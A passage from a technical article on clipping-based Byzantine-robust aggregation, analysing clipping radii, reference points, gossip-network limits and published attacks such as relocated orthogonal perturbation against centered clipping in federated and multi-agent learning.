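$$\nu = \frac{2f}{n-3f}.$$

The guarantee holds for any vectors, including messages between acting agents, whereas the 2021 theorem for centered clipping assumed the vectors were drawn independently from one distribution. The new bound also shrinks faster. With a tenth of the senders compromised, $a$ is 0.22, so four steps reduce the starting squared error more than a hundredfold, compared with almost 190 steps under the 2021 bound.

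### Small teams

With one attacker among five senders, the formula gives $\nu = 1$, so the squared error may be as large as the honest messages' mean squared distance from their mean. With one attacker among four, it gives $\nu = 2$. With one among three, $a = 1$ and the proof gives no guarantee. The lower bound $f/(n-2f)$ is 1/3, 1/2 and 1 in these three cases, respectively, so there seems to be a lot of room for improvement.

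For a single attacker, most of that gap comes from a loose bound in the proof. With $f = 1$, the radius is the second-largest residual, so the rule shortens only one message. If that message is honest and has a residual of length $R$, clipping removes $R - \tau$ and the attacker adds at most $\tau$, for a total of $R$. If the message is the attacker's, clipping removes nothing from the honest messages and the attacker adds $\tau$, which is the length of an honest residual. In both cases, the error is at most the length of one honest residual divided by $n-1$. Replacing $2f = 2$ with 1 in the rest of the proof gives $\nu = 1/(n-2)$, which equals the lower bound. For larger $f$, the same argument lets us replace $2f$ with $2f-1$, which gives $\nu = (2f-1)/(n-3f+1)$.

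| Senders | Compromised | $2f/(n-3f)$ | With the closer count | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | none | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 9 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/7 | 1/7 |
| 9 | 2 | 4/3 | 3/4 | 2/5 |

Against one compromised teammate, no aggregator can guarantee a smaller worst-case $\nu$ than the ranking rule does after enough steps. For the geometric median, Gaucher and colleagues list $\nu = 4(1 + \frac{f}{n-2f})^2$, which is about 7.1 for one attacker among five senders. But the geometric median's guarantee covers a larger share of attackers. With two attackers among five, its $\nu$ is 36, while the ranking rule has no guarantee because its proof holds only when fewer than about a third of the senders are attackers.

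Even $\nu = 1/3$ permits a large error if the honest messages are far apart.

### Getting $f$ wrong

Attackers can influence the radius by choosing where their residuals rank. If all $f$ attackers send distant messages, the radius, which is the $2f$-th largest residual overall, equals the $f$-th largest honest residual. If they all send messages close to the estimate, the radius drops to the $2f$-th largest honest residual. The radius always lies between these two values, and the proof allows for this variation.

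That protection can fail if $f$ is too low. If the receiver plans for one attacker but there are two, both can send distant messages. The second-largest residual is then one of theirs, so they can make the radius as large as they like. Overestimating $f$ is safer but has drawbacks. In a team of nine, planning for two attackers instead of one raises the guaranteed $\nu$ from 1/7 to 3/4, and the receiver clips more honest messages even when nobody attacks.

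The rule can also discard an honest warning that only one teammate sends. In the earlier example of four zeros and a one, a receiver starting at 0 gets a radius of 0 and ignores the warning.

### One radius for everyone, or one each

Clipping $2f$ messages appeared earlier in work on agents that train without a server and exchange model parameters. *Byzantine-Robust Gossip* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2024) compared a single radius for the whole network with a separate radius for each receiver.

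With a shared radius, any two honest agents clip each other's vectors equally, so clipping alone never shifts the network's average. But the agents may never agree. Suppose one honest agent holds 1 and all the others hold 0. If the attackers also report 0 and have more links than that agent has honest neighbors, a radius small enough to contain the attackers can cut off every link that would carry the 1 to other agents.

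With separate radii, each receiver clips twice as many messages as it has compromised neighbors. In a fully connected team, the honest agents then converge to a common vector if fewer than a fifth of the agents are compromised. Both the attackers and the unequal clipping can shift this vector away from the correct value. Agreement matters less for a team that only needs good aggregates at each time step, and with separate radii, agents don't have to coordinate with teammates who may be lying.

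### Formulas that need the honest messages

Theorists often set the radius with a formula that no receiver can evaluate. A prominent example is ClippedGossip, which He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip*, designed for training without a server. Each agent clips its neighbors' parameters around its own and takes a weighted average. If agent $i$ gives neighbor $j$ the weight $W_{ij}$, and its compromised neighbors have a total weight of $\delta_i$, the radius in the theory is

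$$\tau_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{\delta_i}\sum_{j\ \text{honest}} W_{ij}\,\mathbb{E}\|x_i - x_j\|^2}.$$

Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx object that to set the radius, the agent would have to know how much its neighbors' vectors vary and which neighbors are honest. They add that the experiments used a rule of thumb that the theory does not support.

With equal weights and fixed vectors, the formula reduces to $\tau^2 = \frac{1}{f}\sum r_i^2$, summed over the honest residuals. Wang and colleagues use the same radius in their theory, written differently. It clips at most $f$ honest messages, because the squares of $f+1$ residuals longer than $\tau$ would sum to more than $f\tau^2$, the total for all the honest residuals. In practice it usually clips fewer, so it tends to be larger than the best radius for the error bound above. In the running example from (1.4, 0.5), it is 1.43, nearly twice the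 0.78 from the ranking.

He and colleagues also propose a version that an agent can compute. The agent sorts its neighbors by distance and keeps the nearest ones, up to a total weight of $1-\delta_{\max}$, where $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest weight that attackers could have at any agent. The radius is the square root of the weighted sum of the kept neighbors' squared distances. With weights of 1/5, this gives 0.64 in the example. The receiver again needs a bound on the attackers' share, and if that bound is right, attackers can lower the radius but not raise it, because distant messages are not kept. A compromised teammate that copies the reference point replaces an honest one among the kept neighbors and lowers the radius to 0.53.

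Wang and colleagues instead estimate the honest spread with medians, as the previous section described. An honest majority keeps a median within the range of honest values, so an attacker can't inflate the estimate without limit, but it can shrink the estimate to zero. Suppose the compromised teammate in the example copies an honest teammate's message, (1, 0). Three of the five messages then have 1 as their first coordinate, and three have 0 as their second, so the coordinate-wise median is (1, 0) and the estimated spread is zero. A receiver that also used that median as its reference point would get a radius of zero and stay at the median, 0.71 from the honest mean.

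Attackers can also raise an adaptive radius gradually over many rounds. Gaucher and colleagues (2024) suggest an attack that drives the honest agents' parameters apart. The larger spread raises the thresholds in the next round, which lets the attackers push harder. The attack requires agents that carry their vectors from round to round. A receiver that gets fresh messages each round is less exposed, unless its teammates' next messages depend on what the attacker made them do.

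### Radii based on message length

Some rules choose the radius from the lengths of the vectors and don't need a reference point. Adaptive Robust Clipping, or ARC, comes from Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *The Vital Role of Gradient Clipping in Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Learning*. The server sorts the gradients by length and computes

$$k = \left\lfloor \frac{2f(n-f)}{n} \right\rfloor.$$

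ARC shortens the $k$ longest gradients to the length of the next longest, then passes all of them to another robust aggregator. With one attacker, $k$ is 1 for any team size. In the running example, ARC would shorten (-20, 0) to (-2.24, 0), which is as long as the longest honest message.

When fewer than half the senders are compromised, $k$ is at least $f$, so after clipping no corrupted vector is longer than the longest honest one. ARC raises the $\nu$ of the aggregator that follows it by at most $2f/(n-2f)$, which is 2/3 for one attacker among five senders. It can't make the plain average robust, because the plain average has no finite $\nu$. It also has the same weakness as norm clipping when honest messages lie far from zero.

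An attacker can make ARC clip an honest teammate's message by sending a short one. If the attacker and three honest teammates send zero vectors while a fourth reports a danger, the second-longest message has length zero, so ARC clips the report to zero.

Norm clipping with a fixed radius has no finite $\nu$, and Allouah and colleagues proved that adding a robust aggregator after it doesn't help. In their experiments, ten honest workers with very different data and three attackers trained a model on MNIST digits by exchanging gradients with a server. A fixed radius of 2 protected the training when the attackers reversed their gradients, but failed completely when the attackers trained on wrong labels. ARC helped in both cases.

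ClippedClustering sets the clipping radius without using $f$. Li, Ngai and Voigt (2023), in *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning*, set it to the median length of all the updates the server has received so far, which they argue a minority of attackers cannot control. After clipping, the server splits the updates into two groups by direction and averages the larger group.

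The median vector length stays within the range of honest lengths, but attackers can still move it. If a quarter of the senders are compromised and always send very long vectors, the overall median sits at about the 67th percentile of the honest lengths. If they always send very short ones, it drops to about the 33rd. With 40% compromised, attackers can move the median to anywhere from about the 17th percentile to the 83rd.

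An attacker who knows the clipping radius can exploit it without changing it. Li and colleagues designed an attack on their own rule in which compromised clients choose vectors that point as far from the true direction as possible while staying in the larger group. The clients then scale these vectors to exactly the clipping radius.

### Does the exact value matter?

Early evidence suggested that the clipping radius hardly affects accuracy. In 2021 Karimireddy and colleagues tried radii of 0.1, 10 and 1000 for centered clipping of gradients and found little difference in accuracy. A study by He and colleagues found a similar result for clipping model parameters. They tried five radii between 0.1 and 10 on a network of ten honest workers and two attackers, under three kinds of attack, and accuracy was about the same each time.

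The 2021 tests were surprisingly insensitive to a ten-thousandfold change in the radius. A radius of 1000 presumably clipped almost nothing, so the rule was close to a plain average and something other than clipping kept the training on course. Wang and colleagues suggest this was probably because the attacks in those tests sent vectors no larger than the honest ones, so a radius that was much too large did little harm. In their own tests, described earlier, oversized vectors did real damage to the Huber aggregator.

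Li and colleagues found the same weakness when five of 20 clients were compromised. In one test on MNIST, the attackers sent the average honest gradient multiplied by -100. Centered clipping ended with 0.8% accuracy, and ClippedClustering with 97.0%. Large random noise reduced centered clipping's accuracy to 10.1%.

I suspect that the radius, more than centered clipping itself, caused this poor result. It was probably far too large for these gradients. In the same comparison, centered clipping matched the plain average to within 0.01 percentage points without an attack and under each of four milder attacks, which would be unlikely if it were really clipping.

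An adaptive radius can also fail. When attackers used the small shifts described by Baruch and colleagues, ClippedClustering's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 10.0%, no better than guessing. The radius matters most when an attacker sends long vectors.

### Longer messages need a larger radius

A radius that suits messages of 10 entries will be too small for messages of 1,000. Suppose each entry of an honest residual varies around zero with variance $\sigma^2$. The squared length is the sum of the squared entries, so with $d$ entries it averages $d\sigma^2$. A typical length is therefore about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. If a designer expands messages from 64 entries to 256 and the variation per entry stays the same, the radius has to double to clip the same share of messages.

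If the entries are also independent and roughly normal, the residuals have similar lengths. With $\sigma = 1$ and 100 entries, most lengths fall between 9 and 11. A radius of 9 clips about nine in ten honest messages, and a radius of 11 clips fewer than one in ten. A fixed radius therefore has to be nearly exact, while one set by ranking falls in the right range automatically. Entries of learned messages are probably correlated, which spreads the lengths out and makes the exact radius matter less.

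The larger radius helps an attacker who changes only one entry. With 100 entries, a radius of 10 and one attacker among five, the bias $f\tau/(n-f)$ in that entry can reach 2.5, while honest messages typically vary by 1 there. With a single entry and a radius of 1, the bias could reach only 0.25.

No choice of radius removes this problem, because the guarantee bounds the error relative to the honest vectors' total spread over all entries. Gaucher and colleagues point to an aggregator based on filtering, whose error depends only on the spread in the direction where the honest vectors vary most. If they vary equally in 100 directions, the spread in any one of them is a hundredth of the total.

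### When the scale changes

A designer could record honest messages during training and set the radius at, say, the 90th percentile of their residuals. This method is simple, and an attacker can't manipulate the radius after deployment. It works as long as the scale of honest messages doesn't change.

The training objective doesn't fix the scale of the messages. If a team keeps learning, its networks could double every message and halve the weights that receive them, and the agents would behave exactly as before. The scale may also change without further learning, if situations unlike those in training cause the networks to produce unusually large or small vectors. If the messages in the running example doubled, a radius of 0.78 would clip all four honest ones. If they shrank to a tenth, the same radius would let the attacker shift the result by 0.2, although the honest messages would then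 be only 0.07 from their mean.

Rules that use a long history adjust late. Suppose honest updates have length 10 for 1,000 rounds and length 1 afterwards. The median of the whole history stays at 10 for another 1,000 rounds, during which an attacker can send vectors ten times as long as the honest ones without any clipping. A rule that uses a shorter history would adjust sooner, but attackers could influence it in fewer rounds.

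A radius computed from the current messages has no such delay. If all messages and the reference point double, the $2f$-th largest residual doubles too. The receiver could also cap the radius at a fixed value, so that even more than $f$ attackers could move the result only a limited distance per step. The guarantee would fail whenever honest residuals exceeded this cap, so the cap should be well above any residual seen in training.

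But the ranking can produce a large radius either because the honest messages are widely spread or because the reference point is bad. If the reference point is 10 away from a tight cluster of honest messages, every honest residual has a length of about 10, so the radius is also about 10. With five senders, a single step can then leave an error of about 2.5, no matter how closely the honest teammates agree.

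## Choosing the reference point

A reference point far from the honest messages causes errors at any clipping radius. If the radius is small, the receiver clips away most of what its honest teammates send. If the radius is large enough to cover the distance, a compromised teammate can shift the receiver's result further. A receiver can get its reference point from at least five places.

| Reference point | Cost | Close to the honest mean when | Who can move it |
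|---|---|---|---|
| Zero or another fixed vector | None | Honest messages always cluster there | Nobody after deployment |
| The previous aggregate | Storing one vector | Honest messages change slowly | Attackers, through earlier messages |
| The receiver's own vector | None | Teammates hold similar vectors | Attackers, but only if earlier aggregates shape it |
| A median of the current messages | Waiting for all messages and computing the median | Most senders are honest and roughly agree | Attackers, within limits |
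| A prediction from the receiver's own observations | Training and running a predictor | The observations reveal what teammates will send | Anyone who can change what the receiver observes |

A designer could use the average honest message recorded during training as the fixed reference point instead of zero. This would solve the problem in the earlier example, where adding 100 to every message ruined norm clipping. But the average is taken over all situations, so it may be far from the honest messages in any particular one.

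A median used as the reference point responds immediately when the honest messages change. In the running example, the coordinate-wise median is (1, 0), which has an error of 0.71. One clipping step from there with $\tau = 1$ reduces the error to 0.39, and a second reduces it to 0.29. Clipping also restores some influence to a teammate the median ignores, such as one who sends a 1 when the other four send 0.

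Starting from the median also limits how many steps the receiver needs. Wang and colleagues, who proposed the truncated quadratic, give a $\nu$ of about 7.1 for the coordinate-wise median with one attacker among five. With this starting point, the single-attacker bound for the ranking rule guarantees that the squared error is at most 2.0 times the honest messages' mean squared distance from their mean after one step, 0.76 times after two and 0.44 times after three, wherever the honest messages lie.

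The receiver could use a prediction of the messages as its reference point, though this is not an established method. If the team trains in a safe simulation, the receiver sees plenty of honest messages and could learn to predict their average from its own observations. The bound of Otsuka and colleagues, $10\,\delta V^2$, suits this idea because it requires a reference point that the receiver fixes before the messages arrive. $V^2$ would then measure how much of the messages the receiver can't predict, which is also the part it most needs. If a teammate reports a fire in a room the receiver can't see, the residual is long and the receiver clips it as it would a false report.

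### How far a running reference lags

Karimireddy and colleagues used the previous aggregate as the default reference point for gradients. This works well because gradients usually change little between rounds, and momentum slows the change further. But a team's messages can change completely in one time step.

Suppose the honest teammates in the running example had been recommending three steps west, so the receiver's reference point is (-3, 0.5). Then the situation changes and they send the usual four messages, whose mean is (1.5, 0.5), 4.5 from the reference point. With $\tau = 1$, the receiver clips all the honest residuals, which have lengths between 4.03 and 5.02. Each honest message then contributes about 1 east and the corrupted one contributes 1 west, for a sum of about 2.98 east. Dividing by the five messages gives a shift of about 0.6, so the new estimate is (-2.4, 0.49), still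 3.9 from the honest mean.

Clipping around an outdated reference point can be worse than clipping around zero. In this example, the outdated point leaves an error almost as large as the plain average's 4.3, while clipping around zero with the same radius would have left an error of only 1.02.

If the messages stay the same and the receiver takes one clipping step per time step, its output points west for five time steps while every honest teammate recommends east. Without the attacker, it would still point west for three. In general, when the honest messages are all far away in the same direction and the attackers pull the other way, one step covers at most

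$$\frac{n-2f}{n}\,\tau.$$

With two attackers among five, this is only $0.2\tau$. The attackers therefore slow the receiver's reaction as well as biasing its final estimate, and both effects are dangerous for a car that has to brake within two time steps.

The receiver can reduce the lag by clipping several times before it acts or by using a larger radius. The table shows the example's error after different numbers of steps from (-3, 0.5). The last row uses the ranking rule, which sets the radius to the second-largest residual and divides by four.

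| Radius | Error after 1 step | After 3 steps | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.25 |
| Set by ranking | 1.3 | 0.27 | 0.22 |

A larger fixed radius speeds up the first step but leaves a larger permanent bias, $f\tau/(n-f)$. Extra steps at a small radius avoid that bias, but they take more computation and let a dishonest majority move the output farther.

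Extra steps also lose the benefit of a good reference point, as they did from (1.4, 0.5) earlier. Wang and colleagues describe a more extreme case, with 19 clients, nine of them compromised. The honest vectors scatter around (0, 0) and the corrupted ones around (10, 10). Even when the Huber estimate started at the true mean of the honest vectors, 100 iterations moved it to a biased point. Like the radius, the number of steps determines how much the receiver relies on its messages rather than its reference point.

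The ranking rule does best here because its radius starts at 5.02 and shrinks as the estimate gets closer. However, it gives the attacker more influence right after the change, when the radius is largest. A receiver with a small fixed radius could still detect a problem by counting the residuals that exceed the radius. At most $f$ senders are compromised, so if the count is greater than $f$, at least one of those residuals comes from an honest message. The receiver could then take more steps or restart from a median.

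Otsuka and colleagues limit how far a running reference can get from zero. Their server starts it at zero, then uses the previous round's average, moving it back into a ball of radius $G$ around zero if it falls outside. They assume that no honest gradient is longer than $G$. Two points in the ball are at most $2G$ apart, so with $\tau = 2G$ the server never clips an honest gradient, and clipping causes no lag. The drawback is that attackers can cause an error of up to $4G$ times the compromised share. For messages, a designer could confine the reference point to the region where honest messages fell during training. Without some limit, attackers may be able to poison the running reference gradually.

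### Clipping around one's own vector

An agent can avoid relying on past messages by using its own vector as the reference point. This is self-centered clipping, which He and colleagues use on model parameters in ClippedGossip. Each agent improves its model with a momentum step, sends the parameters to its neighbors, and updates its own with

$$x_i^{\text{new}} = x_i + \sum_j W_{ij}\,(x_j - x_i)\,\min\left(1, \frac{\tau_i}{\|x_j - x_i\|}\right).$$

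The weight $W_{ij}$ that agent $i$ gives agent $j$ is zero unless they are neighbors, and each agent's weights, including the one it gives itself, sum to one. Two honest neighbors give each other equal weight. For example, each pair can use $1/(d+1)$, where $d$ is the larger of their two neighbor counts. A compromised agent can lie about its count, but an honest agent with $d_i$ neighbors never gives it more than $1/(d_i+1)$.

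The communication graph matters because agents hear from distant teammates only through others. He et al. use the spectral gap, $\gamma$, to measure how well the honest agents are connected. One round of plain averaging among the honest agents would reduce their root-mean-square distance from their overall mean to at most $1-\gamma$ times its previous value. When every agent weights all agents equally, $\gamma = 1$ and one round brings them all to the mean. If the honest agents are split into groups with no link between them, $\gamma = 0$.

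Let $\rho^2$ be the honest agents' mean squared distance from their average, and $\delta_{\max}$ the largest total weight that compromised neighbors have at any honest agent. With a suitable radius, one round of ClippedGossip reduces the mean squared distance from the old average to at most

$$\left(1-\gamma+c\sqrt{\delta_{\max}}\right)^2\rho^2,$$

where $c$ is a constant. The honest average itself may shift, by a squared distance of at most $c^2\delta_{\max}\rho^2$. Without attackers, the first bound is the usual one for plain averaging. With them, the agents are sure to get closer only if $\gamma$ exceeds $c\sqrt{\delta_{\max}}$. As they do, $\rho$ shrinks, each agent's own vector becomes a better reference point, and the attackers have less room to push. (The radius that achieves this depends on knowing who is honest.)

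Any method can fail when the network is poorly connected. In an example from He and colleagues, two large groups, A and B, are joined by a single link, and one attacker is connected to both. Everyone in A holds 0. In the first case, everyone in B also holds 0, and the attacker pretends to speak for a similar group whose members all hold 1. In the second case, everyone in B holds 1, and the attacker's imaginary group holds 0. Group A receives the same information in both cases, but the correct average is 0 in the first and 0.5 in the second. Group A must therefore make a large error in at least one case, even though the attacker controls only two links.

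Their main experiment used this two-group layout without any attackers. One group had MNIST digits 0 to 4 and the other had 5 to 9. The geometric median, the trimmed mean and a rule called MOZI all stalled at about 50% accuracy. An agent at the junction receives only one model from the other group, and these rules discard it because it looks like an outlier. ClippedGossip shrinks the difference between that model and the agent's own but still uses it, and it matched the accuracy of plain averaging. Adding a second link between the groups raised $\gamma$ from 0.0154 to 0.0286 and sped up ClippedGossip's learning, but the other three rules stayed near 50%.

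A similar test on CIFAR-10 by He and colleagues shows that separate groups can each reach high accuracy while settling on different solutions. Even when both groups had the same kind of data, models trained with the geometric median or the trimmed mean reached over 80% accuracy when averaged within a group, but less than 30% when averaged across groups.

They then added two attackers to better-connected networks of nine or ten honest agents. ClippedGossip did best under every attack they tried, with the geometric median second. Clipping's advantage over a median was smaller on these easier networks than on the two-group layout.

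Peng and colleagues also recommend an agent's own parameters as a generally good starting point. The case is weaker for messages between acting agents. Training pulls the honest parameters closer together each round, but nothing similar makes a firefighter's message resemble a bomb-defuser's. An agent's own message is a reasonable reference when everyone reports on the same thing, such as the position of a shared target, and encodes it the same way. If the receiver in the running example would itself have sent (1, 0), one step with $\tau = 1$ leaves an error of 0.39, the same as with the median. If its role had led it to send (-3, 0.5), the error would be 3.9, the same as with the outdated reference.

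### How many attackers a network can tolerate

The theory of ClippedGossip leaves a large gap between the cases it covers and those that are impossible. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2024) set out to close this gap in *Achieving Optimal Breakdown for Byzantine Robust Gossip*. They require only that the honest agents be closer on average to their original mean after communicating than before. Agents that ignore all messages narrowly fail this test because their distance from the mean doesn't change.

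Let $b$ be the largest number of compromised neighbors that any honest agent has, and let $\mu$ be the algebraic connectivity of the honest agents' network. Algebraic connectivity is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the network's Laplacian matrix, which has each agent's neighbor count on the diagonal and -1 for each link. It is zero if the network is disconnected and equals the number of honest agents if every pair of them is linked. Gaucher and colleagues proved that if $2b \ge \mu$, no algorithm can pass the test on every network with that $\mu$.

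The proof uses three groups of equal size, one of which is entirely compromised. Every agent is connected to all the other agents in its own group and to $b$ agents in each of the other groups. Suppose an honest group holds $x$, a second group reports $x$, and the third reports something else. If the third group is compromised, the honest agents already agree on $x$, so a robust algorithm must leave them there. The first group can't rule this out, so it has to stay at $x$.

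Suppose the two honest groups hold different vectors, $x$ and $y$, and the attackers report $x$ to the first group and $y$ to the second. Each honest group sees the attackers agree with it and keeps its vector, so the two honest groups' vectors never get closer. The honest network in this example has $\mu = 2b$, which gives the bound. A particular network may tolerate more attackers. The attack also requires compromised agents to tell different neighbors different things, so a channel that forces every sender to broadcast one message to everyone would block it.

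To approach this limit, Gaucher and colleagues proposed CG+, a version of ClippedGossip whose radius each agent can compute. The radius is the $(b+1)$-th largest distance to a neighbor. They reported a guarantee whenever $2(b+1) < \mu$, which nearly matches the limit. But one lemma in the proof has a sign error. Suppose $b = 2$, the honest residuals have lengths 10, 1 and 1, and both attackers send distant vectors. The third-largest distance is 10, so the attackers' clipped vectors can add up to length 20. This exceeds the lemma's bound on the total error, which is the sum of the three largest honest residuals, or 12.

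The final version, *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* (2024), renamed the rule CS+ and changed the radius to the $2b$-th largest distance. In this example, the radius is the fourth-largest distance, which is 1. The attackers can then contribute at most 2, and clipping removes 9 from the longest honest residual, for a total of 11. The corrected guarantee requires $4b < \mu$. The same analysis covers nearest-neighbor averaging, which discards the $b$ farthest vectors instead of clipping them, but that rule requires $8b < \mu$.

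In a fully connected team with one attacker, the impossibility result rules out any guarantee with fewer than three honest agents. CS+ has a guarantee with five or more honest agents, and discarding has one with nine or more. Clipping could in principle work with as few as three, because it reaches that limit when the radius is chosen with knowledge of who is honest. It is an open question whether a practical rule can do the same.

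Clipping also did better than discarding in the 2024 experiments. Two groups of 13 honest agents trained on MNIST, with each agent linked to everyone in its own group, 8 agents in the other group and 6 attackers. The connectivity was 16, so the theoretical limit was fewer than 8 attackers per agent. An attack designed to drive the two groups apart stopped nearest-neighbor averaging, which discards messages, from learning, but both clipping methods learned: CG+ and ClippedGossip with its rule-of-thumb radius. Clipping can therefore work in practice beyond its corrected guarantee, which does not cover six attackers per agent in this setup.

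The final version varied the number of attackers and used data that differed more between agents. CS+ performed well, but the splitting attack now disrupted both ClippedGossip and the rules that discard vectors. Each MNIST setting used only one random seed, so the exact ranking is uncertain.

An acting agent also can't wait forever for a missing message, and attackers could exploit this by sending nothing. Gaucher and colleagues show that an agent may proceed with up to $b$ messages missing, but this halves the proven limit on the number of attackers, which becomes $8b < \mu$ for CS+.

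### Clipping twice

A receiver can also combine two reference points. In *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Online Resource Allocation*, Wang, Ling and colleagues (2025) studied agents that share out a resource, such as power stations that must jointly meet demand at low cost. Each station keeps a dual variable, which works like a price on missing the demand, and exchanges it with its neighbors. The dual variables are vectors that affect what the agents do next, but they aren't gradients, model parameters or learned messages.

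Each agent first applies a version of ARC, the length-based rule from the previous section. This rule shortens any vector longer than the $(b+1)$-th longest to that length, so again no vector is longer than the longest honest one. The agent then clips the resulting vectors around its own vector and takes a weighted average.

Self-centered clipping keeps the result close to a weighted average of the honest vectors, with a squared error of at most a constant $\rho$ (different from the one above) times their weighted spread. This bound isn't enough here because the spread can grow with the vectors. Each round's error can make the vectors longer, which allows a larger error in the next round. According to the proof, they could grow by a factor of $1+2\sqrt{\rho}$ per round. With $\rho = 0.01$, that is 20% a round, and the resulting prices would soon cause wild changes in output.

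Norm clipping stops this growth by ensuring that aggregation never produces a vector longer than the longest honest one. After the first stage, every vector, including the agent's own, lies in a ball around zero whose radius is the length of the longest honest vector. Clipping around the agent's own vector moves each of the others straight toward it, so they all stay in the ball, and so does their average.

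For example, suppose four honest agents all hold a price of 1 and a compromised one sends 100. With equal weights and a self-centered radius of 0.5, the price rises to 1.1, then 1.2, and keeps rising. Clipping norms first prevents this growth, because 100 becomes 1 and the price stays at 1. But the average can still be inaccurate, because the attacker could send -1 instead, which passes the first stage and lowers the price to 0.9.

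In simulations with one compromised station out of six, and two out of 60, the mismatch between supply and demand grew much more slowly with the combined method than without a defense. It still grew in proportion to time, which the researchers consider unavoidable when the agents' costs differ. The attackers sent only constant or random false values. The simulations set the self-centered radius using the theory of He and colleagues, which no real agent could apply, so the results may be somewhat optimistic.

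The same feedback could affect acting agents with memory, if each agent's memory takes in the aggregate and shapes its next message. A first stage of norm clipping would stop aggregation from lengthening the vectors, though the agents' networks could still amplify them afterwards. Norm clipping would also need messages that naturally lie around zero. The power stations' prices do, because they start at zero and a penalty in the algorithm keeps pulling them back toward it.

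## Attacks that exploit the reference point

Clipping around the previous aggregate gives attackers a reference point that they can find and move. Özfatura and colleagues (2022) noticed in *Byzantines can also Learn from History* that the usual attacks on centered clipping didn't exploit this. Those attacks added a harmful perturbation to the mean of the current honest messages, while the server measured residuals from the previous aggregate. Özfatura and colleagues call this the target-reference mismatch and argue that it made centered clipping look safer than it is.

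In federated learning, a compromised client can recover the previous aggregate by subtracting the latest model it received from the one before and dividing the difference by the learning rate.

### Where the push starts

Suppose the receiver in the running example has its reference point at (0, 0.5) and a radius of 1. The honest mean is (1.5, 0.5), and the compromised teammate wants to push the result north, along the second coordinate. If it adds a push of 1 to the honest mean, it sends (1.5, 1.5). The residual is (1.5, 1), which clipping shortens to (0.83, 0.55). Most of this clipped residual points east, toward the honest mean, so the message partly helps the receiver. If the teammate adds the same push to the reference point instead, it sends (0, 1.5). The residual is (0, 1), which points entirely north and which clipping leaves unchanged.

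Clipping scales each residual by $\min(1, \tau/\|x_i - v\|)$, which depends on the residual's length but not its direction. A residual of length 1 keeps its full length whether it points toward the honest mean, away from it or sideways.

An attacker who can send long messages doesn't need to know the reference point. If the compromised teammate sends (1.5, 100.5), the clipped residual is about (0.01, 1), almost the same as in the relocated attack. Relocation matters to attackers who want the largest possible clipped residual from a short message, for instance because the receiver also looks for outliers.

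### Relocated orthogonal perturbation

Özfatura and colleagues used this idea to build an attack called relocated orthogonal perturbation (ROP). The attacker first picks a target direction, by default a blend of 90% previous aggregate and 10% current honest mean. It then takes a vector of all ones and subtracts the part that lies along the target, which leaves a vector perpendicular to the target. It scales this vector to a chosen length, usually 1, and adds it to the previous aggregate. Every compromised client sends the result.

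Pushing at a right angle to the honest direction is a compromise. A push directly against that direction does more harm per unit of length, but a server that compares directions can easily spot it. A sideways push is harder to spot and still takes the model off course if it points the same way in every round. It keeps pointing the same way here because the attacker always starts from the same vector of ones and worker momentum makes the target change slowly. Momentum was meant to expose small persistent pushes, but it also helps the attacker keep its push steady. Part of each push ends up in the next reference point.

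A server that checked angles against its own reference point would suspect the wrong clients. With a radius of 1 and momentum of 0.9, the attackers' vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.44 with the previous aggregate, and the honest average had 0.07. (A value of 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.)

### Comparison with older attacks

The main experiments compare ROP with two older attacks. In Baruch and colleagues' ALIE ("A Little Is Enough"), each compromised client sends the honest mean with every entry shifted by a small number of standard deviations. In inner product manipulation (IPM), each compromised client sends the honest mean multiplied by a small negative number, here -0.2, to turn the aggregate against the honest direction.

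The table shows the final accuracy, in percent, of a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, averaged over five runs. Five of the 25 clients were compromised, and all clients had similar data. The clients sent momentum vectors, and the server took one clipping step per round.

| Radius | Momentum | ROP | ALIE | IPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 20.3 | 40.7 | 64.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 39.8 | 72.2 | 72.0 |
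| 0.1 | 0.99 | 64.8 | 80.1 | 74.6 |
| 1 | 0 | 22.8 | 36.9 | 68.3 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 46.2 | 80.1 | 86.3 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 48.9 | 84.6 | 85.8 |

A follow-up paper, *Aggressive, Imperceptible, or Both* (Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues, 2024), reports that the same network with the same number of clients reaches 88.5% without attackers. At a radius of 1, momentum nearly neutralizes both older attacks, but ROP remains very effective. IPM is weak here because, with only five attackers among 25 clients, even a plain average would keep 76% of the honest mean's length and all of its direction.

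The damage depends on the task and the number of attackers. With a radius of 1 and momentum of 0.99, accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, which contains simple clothing images, was 83.8% under ROP and 90.7% under ALIE. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, accuracy was 19.2% under ROP and 59.0% under ALIE. A single attacker among 25 reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to 60.4% without momentum, but only to 85.4% with momentum of 0.9.

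A separate set of runs isolates the effect of relocation. With a radius of 1 and momentum of 0.9, accuracy was 63.6% when the attackers added the same kind of sideways push to the honest mean, 57.8% when they added it halfway between the honest mean and the previous aggregate, and 46.2% when they added it to the previous aggregate. So relocation accounts for about 17 percentage points, and the sideways push did a lot of damage without it. In another run, the attackers used only the previous aggregate to choose both the direction and the location, and accuracy fell to 40.1%. The threat model lets attackers know everything about the honest gradients, but ROP needs none of that knowledge.

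The comparison with ALIE overstates ROP's advantage, however. With five of 25 clients compromised, ALIE's standard formula gives a shift of only about 0.25 standard deviations, and the resulting push is less than half as long as a clipping radius of 1 allows. When Özfatura and colleagues increased the shift in the 2024 follow-up, accuracy under centered clipping with that radius fell from 82% at 0.25 standard deviations to 66% at 0.5 and 50% at 1. At a shift of 1, the server was clipping the attackers' residuals, but successive clipped pushes still pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.97. ALIE had mostly failed against centered clipping because its push was short, and lengthening it removed most of ROP's advantage.

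### Fitting an attack to the radius

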